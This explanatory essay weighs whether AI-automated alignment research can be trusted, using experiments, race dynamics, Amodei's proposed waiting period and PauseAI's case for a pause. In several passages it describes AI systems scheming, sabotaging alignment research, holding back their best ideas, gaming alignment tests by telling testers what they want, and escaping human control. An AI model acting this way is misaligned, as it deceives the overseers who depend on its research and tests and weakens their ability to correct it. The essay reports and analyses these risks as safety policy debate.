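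The assessment can be wrong even if every study is sound, because the studies may share a weakness. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies each have a 50% chance of catching it if it is, with no false alarms. If the studies are independent and all find nothing, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000. If there is also a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and could never have caught it, the same results leave a chance of about 1 in 180, roughly fifty times higher.

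Anthropic's experiments give some reason to take this concern seriously. In April, agents that weren't given different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one basic technique, as did 95% of those for power seeking. A flaw in that technique would affect nearly all of these methods, though similar methods don't necessarily share a fatal flaw.

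In most sciences, researchers eventually find such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and abandoned the idea only after experiments and then special relativity. That delay did no great harm, but with alignment, people might discover the error only after releasing the misaligned system.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. Developers could train AI systems on easier research tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but they can't confirm that it does unless they can already judge the harder work. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make. Some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and existing schemes have no good way to combine them when their uncertainties are correlated.

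The paper describes what could go wrong but does not estimate how likely it is. It acknowledges that human research has many of the same problems. People would also still make most of the important judgements in the early stages of automation. Leike proposes making more of the work measurable by writing a scoring guide for a fuzzy task and refining it until it is hard to cheat. That would help, but somebody would still have to judge whether the guide measures the right thing. A reply to *Alignment is not solved* adds that people cannot set judgement aside as a separate stage to check, because an agent that is only writing code still decides what to plot and which odd results to mention.

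*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI could produce too much output for humans to oversee long before that output becomes too difficult for them to oversee. It quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

### Carlsmith's division

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can check much of alignment research well enough. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he separates research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, where they can only think about whether an argument is right. Whether a training method reduces deception is an experimental question. His standard example of conceptual work is philosophy, where people have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

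Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to make the conceptual work easier to check. Thousands of AIs could, for instance, study how well people judge difficult arguments with AI assistance, or how a model's behaviour on easy tasks predicts its behaviour on hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that deciding what such experiments imply for a much more capable system is itself a fuzzy task. If they are right, less of the field is experimental than it seems.

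Carlsmith concludes that there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that it could fail in many ways. People might not find adequate ways to evaluate the work. The AI systems might be scheming, in which case they could sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. Companies might also not give the research enough time, money and computing power, which is one reason he also wants restraint in developing more capable AI.

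He doesn't think people have to hand everything over, since they could keep supervising AIs that are better researchers than they are. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) explains why that supervision matters. It calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms, because building the system that takes over would be the last alignment work people did. If that system were misaligned, they would have no say in correcting it.

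### Whether capabilities would pull ahead

Even trustworthy alignment research might arrive too late. In *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, Simon Lermen argues that AI will speed up capabilities research well before it does much for alignment research. He developed the point in a talk in June 2026. Lermen points out in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that a model can pass a hard mathematics test only by being good at mathematics, but it might pass an alignment test by working out what the testers want to see. Researchers also broadly agree on what counts as being good at coding but disagree about what alignment means.

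Chen and colleagues share some of this concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model has worked by itself for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do.

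How much AI can speed up alignment research depends on how much of the work people must still do. If people still do the judging and checking, which takes a fifth of their time, and AI does everything else instantly, the research goes only five times as fast. The hundredfold speed-up that Leike described in 2023 requires the human share to fall to 1%. A commenter on Lermen's essay doubted that the gain would be more than threefold, because research that looks good but is faulty takes a long time to check. The April experiment is evidence for a larger gain, since checking was quick, but its problem came with an objective score.

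Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from Lermen's argument, saying that if alignment is likely to fall behind, people should start automating it sooner. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly argues that companies will automate capabilities research anyway, so safety researchers should prepare tests and well-defined projects now and use each new model on them as soon as it appears. At Lermen's talk, someone suggested that alignment might even gain more from automation than capabilities research would, because it has so few researchers. Another questioner thought that AI with much greater mathematical ability might solve theoretical problems that people have been unable to solve. Lermen accepted that such gains were possible but thought them unlikely.

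Starting sooner makes sense for anyone who expects capabilities research to continue regardless. PauseAI wants to stop that research, so the reply is weaker against PauseAI than against Lermen. The reply also doesn't address work that nobody knows how to score.

### What the experiments leave untested

Anthropic's results cover alignment work in which people have already identified the fault and agreed on how to measure it. In such work, AI agents can find training methods quickly and cheaply, and many of the methods work on new tests and on somewhat larger models. It is therefore no longer fair to call the use of AI for this kind of work "untested".

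The agents did not have to discover a fault that nobody had named, or decide what a good test for it would be. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their fixes survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Neither experiment involved conceptual research, or a model so capable that experts could no longer follow what it was doing. The agents also did not have to weigh a large body of conflicting evidence and decide whether the next model is safe to build on, a judgement they would eventually make under the companies' plan.

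## Does racing make it a gamble, and would a pause do better?

PauseAI doubts that companies in a race will take the time needed to decide whether a new model is safe enough to build on. An alignment method that works when researchers check it carefully could fail when they hurry.

### Why PauseAI expects nobody to stop alone

In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI describes countries as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A country that pauses alone gives up most of the benefits of advanced AI but still faces the danger from everyone else's AI.

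The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose two of them must each choose between checking a new model thoroughly and rushing it. These illustrative numbers show how much one company values each outcome:

| | Rival checks | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | 3 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 4 | 2 |

Rushing is better for the company in both columns. Its rival reasons the same way, so both rush and each gets 2. If both had checked, each would have got 3.

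This is why, in *Theory of Change*, PauseAI expects no company or country to pause on its own. It sees two ways to bring about a pause, a treaty or a halt in the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machinery from the Dutch firm ASML.

The dilemma depends on how dangerous the companies think rushing is. A company that feared disaster from its own rushed model might value rushing alone at 2 instead of 4, and would then prefer to check if its rival did too. In that case, inspectors who could confirm that the rival was checking might be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to punish cheats. PauseAI plans for this harder case by proposing economic sanctions against countries that break the treaty, and it says military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

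Meindertsma gave Clearer Thinking an example of race pressure. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months while it made the model easier to control and wrote a long safety report. Then Google, which knew it was behind, rushed out its chatbot Bard with "no mention of safety at all". That overstates it, since when Google announced Bard, it promised to test it for safety. But the example suggests that a company with a lead can take more care than one trying to catch up. If so, the pressure should be worst when the race is close.

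### Evidence from inside the companies

The Superalignment team is the most relevant case, because its whole job was to make automated alignment work. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. He wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, as TIME recounted in a profile later that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company was committed to doing more. That August he said it would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company, the same percentage as in the original promise but now spread over all kinds of safety work.

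This shows that a company can announce a plan for automated alignment and then give it too few resources. It is weaker evidence that rivals were the cause, because a company with no competitors might also prefer products to research. The cause matters less to PauseAI's argument than it may seem, since the research lacks resources either way. But it matters more for the remedy, because an agreement between rivals would relieve race pressure without making a company spend the extra time on safety.

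The companies' own employees supplied better evidence of race pressure in July 2026. More than 1,200 of them, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

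The signers know the pressure first-hand, but the claim that nobody can slow down alone also suits anyone who would rather not slow down. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The signers also did not endorse PauseAI's remedy. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party confirming that everyone else was doing the same.

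Companies sometimes hold back without waiting for rivals. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks after the July security incident. In September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

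So race pressure does not determine every decision, and a simple prisoner's dilemma leaves out the customers, regulators and employees who can penalize carelessness. Amodei goes further, arguing that competition can improve safety in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such messages. He also admits that the race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company which leads in order to set an example speeds up the whole field.

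The delays were also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that withholds a model from customers can also still use it internally, where automated alignment research happens. The shelved release is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue over a failed alignment test, but it is little evidence of whether the company would stop using a model whose alignment is in doubt to help build the next one.

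### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen it substantially. In the meantime, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days and may extend this over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

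The restriction covers capabilities research, so a company could presumably use its new model for alignment research straight away. That would give alignment research a head start with each generation, which is an improvement on the plan PauseAI criticizes. But the two kinds of research would be hard to tell apart, since a better training method may serve both.

How much time would this buy? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model:

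| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and the 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps up its wait throughout. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model, which Amodei called "very substantial", will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

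PauseAI does not appear to have replied to the proposal. Under Amodei's rule, companies would keep training stronger models, and the wait would end on a set date whether or not anyone had solved alignment. PauseAI wants training to stop until developers can guarantee safety. Meindertsma had already argued in 2024 that checks on finished models were not enough, because someone might steal a dangerous AI sitting in a server park or something might go wrong inside the laboratory. A waiting period has the same weakness, since it starts only after the company has built the model.

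Amodei's earlier call for slower development did not soften PauseAI's demands either. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November for a moratorium on advanced AI systems. That is more than three times PauseAI's largest crowd up to the middle of the year.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. His company had sounded more open in June, writing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Lifland's group shares his worry about China but thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead. It therefore wants the United States to pause its research now to show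 that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

### The objections to pausing

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that researchers make progress on alignment by experimenting on capable models, and that a pause would cut them off from those models. PauseAI replies that its proposed agency could approve some larger training runs so that people could learn from bigger systems.

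But the agency would approve a run only if its safety could be assured, and researchers may need the run to find out how to assure it. PauseAI's fallback is to try to augment human intelligence with other technologies, which could take a very long time. The best answer to Belrose comes from Amodei. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers would have plenty to do in the early years of a pause. Belrose's objection would apply again once they had learned all they could from existing models.

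*Hardware keeps improving during a pause.* This is also Belrose's point, and PauseAI calls it a serious concern. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all the added computing power at once, and AI might advance faster than anyone could study it.

The growth would also make a pause harder to enforce, because small numbers of chips are much harder for inspectors to find. A training run that now needs ten thousand chips for a month would cost as much as about 600 of today's chips after ten years, and about 40 after twenty.

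PauseAI would therefore pause relevant hardware improvements too, and would not lift the pause until developers knew how to build safe AI with the better chips. Waiting for that knowledge helps only if the pause ends as planned. If the pause collapses, developers get the accumulated computing power with no safety guarantee. Pausing hardware avoids this but requires a much larger treaty, because the advances that make AI chips cheaper also improve chips for many other purposes. PauseAI admits that its limits on better algorithms would be even harder to enforce, because software is harder to trace.

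One objection to a pause is that less careful developers, or China, would go ahead. PauseAI agrees that a pause in one country could hand the lead to someone worse, which is why it wants a treaty that includes tracking chip sales. It thinks that groups without state backing could not gather the resources to build human-level AI in secret until at least a decade after the big companies could build it. Some advocates of a pause think a halt would help even if only America stopped, because foreign developers would have no American research to copy.

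The supply chain gives governments leverage over future chips. But PauseAI exaggerates when it says the entire AI industry would pause if any one of the three big suppliers did, because companies could keep training on the chips they already own. The leverage also belongs mostly to the United States and its partners, so China may see the arrangement as a way to contain it. China has already called the companies' much milder talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

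Critics at the Internet Governance Project, a research group, doubt that any treaty would hold. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that states would defect, that nobody could force the strongest states to comply, and that enforcement would require global surveillance. Sanctions might work against a small country, but PauseAI does not explain who would impose them on the United States or China. So far the two governments have an incident hotline, which is useful but does not let either inspect the other's data centres.

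*A pause might never end.* PauseAI takes this worry from Nick Bostrom, who fears that concern about AI could make all development taboo. People would then lose the benefits of AI, including any help against other threats to human survival. PauseAI answers that campaigners can reduce the risk by stating clearly when development should resume.

Its stated conditions are unclear, however. Meindertsma defined provably safe AI as a system with a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as creating cyberweapons. Greenberg pointed out that any AI able to find security flaws in software could use them for good or ill, so such an AI might never qualify. Meindertsma called this a very good point and said he was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system. He then suggested that it might be enough if an AI could not escape human control. PauseAI's page on the risks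 of pausing has another condition, a "broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely.

Experts might agree fairly soon that a system was unlikely to escape control, but a mathematical guarantee may be impossible. PauseAI is vague about what would end a pause. According to a commentary from the National University of Singapore, Anthropic's call in June also left unclear what the pause was supposed to lead to.

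### Combining restraint with automated research

Carlsmith sees restraint and automated alignment research as complementary. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly speed up safety work but cannot yet overpower people. Restraint keeps the world in that range longer, and automation lets researchers get more done while it lasts. If AI made alignment research five times as fast, a six-month slowdown would allow 30 months of work at the old pace. AI could also help with restraint, for example by improving the tools inspectors use to verify an agreement.

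PauseAI could accept much of this, but not the building of stronger models. In a slowdown, researchers still get new models to study and can find faults that weaker ones don't have. Less unused computing power builds up than in a halt, and governments can adjust the pace without first agreeing on a definition of "provably safe". But a halt, if it holds, is safer in one respect, because each new model brings companies closer to the unknown level of capability at which they could lose control.

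PauseAI concedes that a badly enforced international pause might be worse than none. Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of reaching superintelligence safely is 80% without a pause, 95% with a pause that holds and 70% with one that breaks. If *p* is the chance that the pause holds, the overall chance of success with a pause is:

0.95*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*) = 0.70 + 0.25*p*

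This is greater than 0.80 only if *p* is greater than 0.40, so pausing does better if the pause has more than a 40% chance of holding.

The answer depends heavily on how likely automated alignment is to succeed without a pause. If its chance of success were 90%, a pause would have to hold more than 80% of the time to be the better choice, but at 75% it would have to hold only 20% of the time. The answer also depends on the alternatives. If a slowdown offered an 86% chance of success, a pause would have to hold 64% of the time to beat it.

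These calculations leave out the deaths caused by delay. At the earlier illustrative rate of six million deaths for each year of delay, a ten-year pause would cause 60 million deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. If a pause that breaks does so early and causes little delay, including these deaths raises the threshold from 40% to only about 41% for a ten-year pause, and to about 47% for a fifty-year pause.
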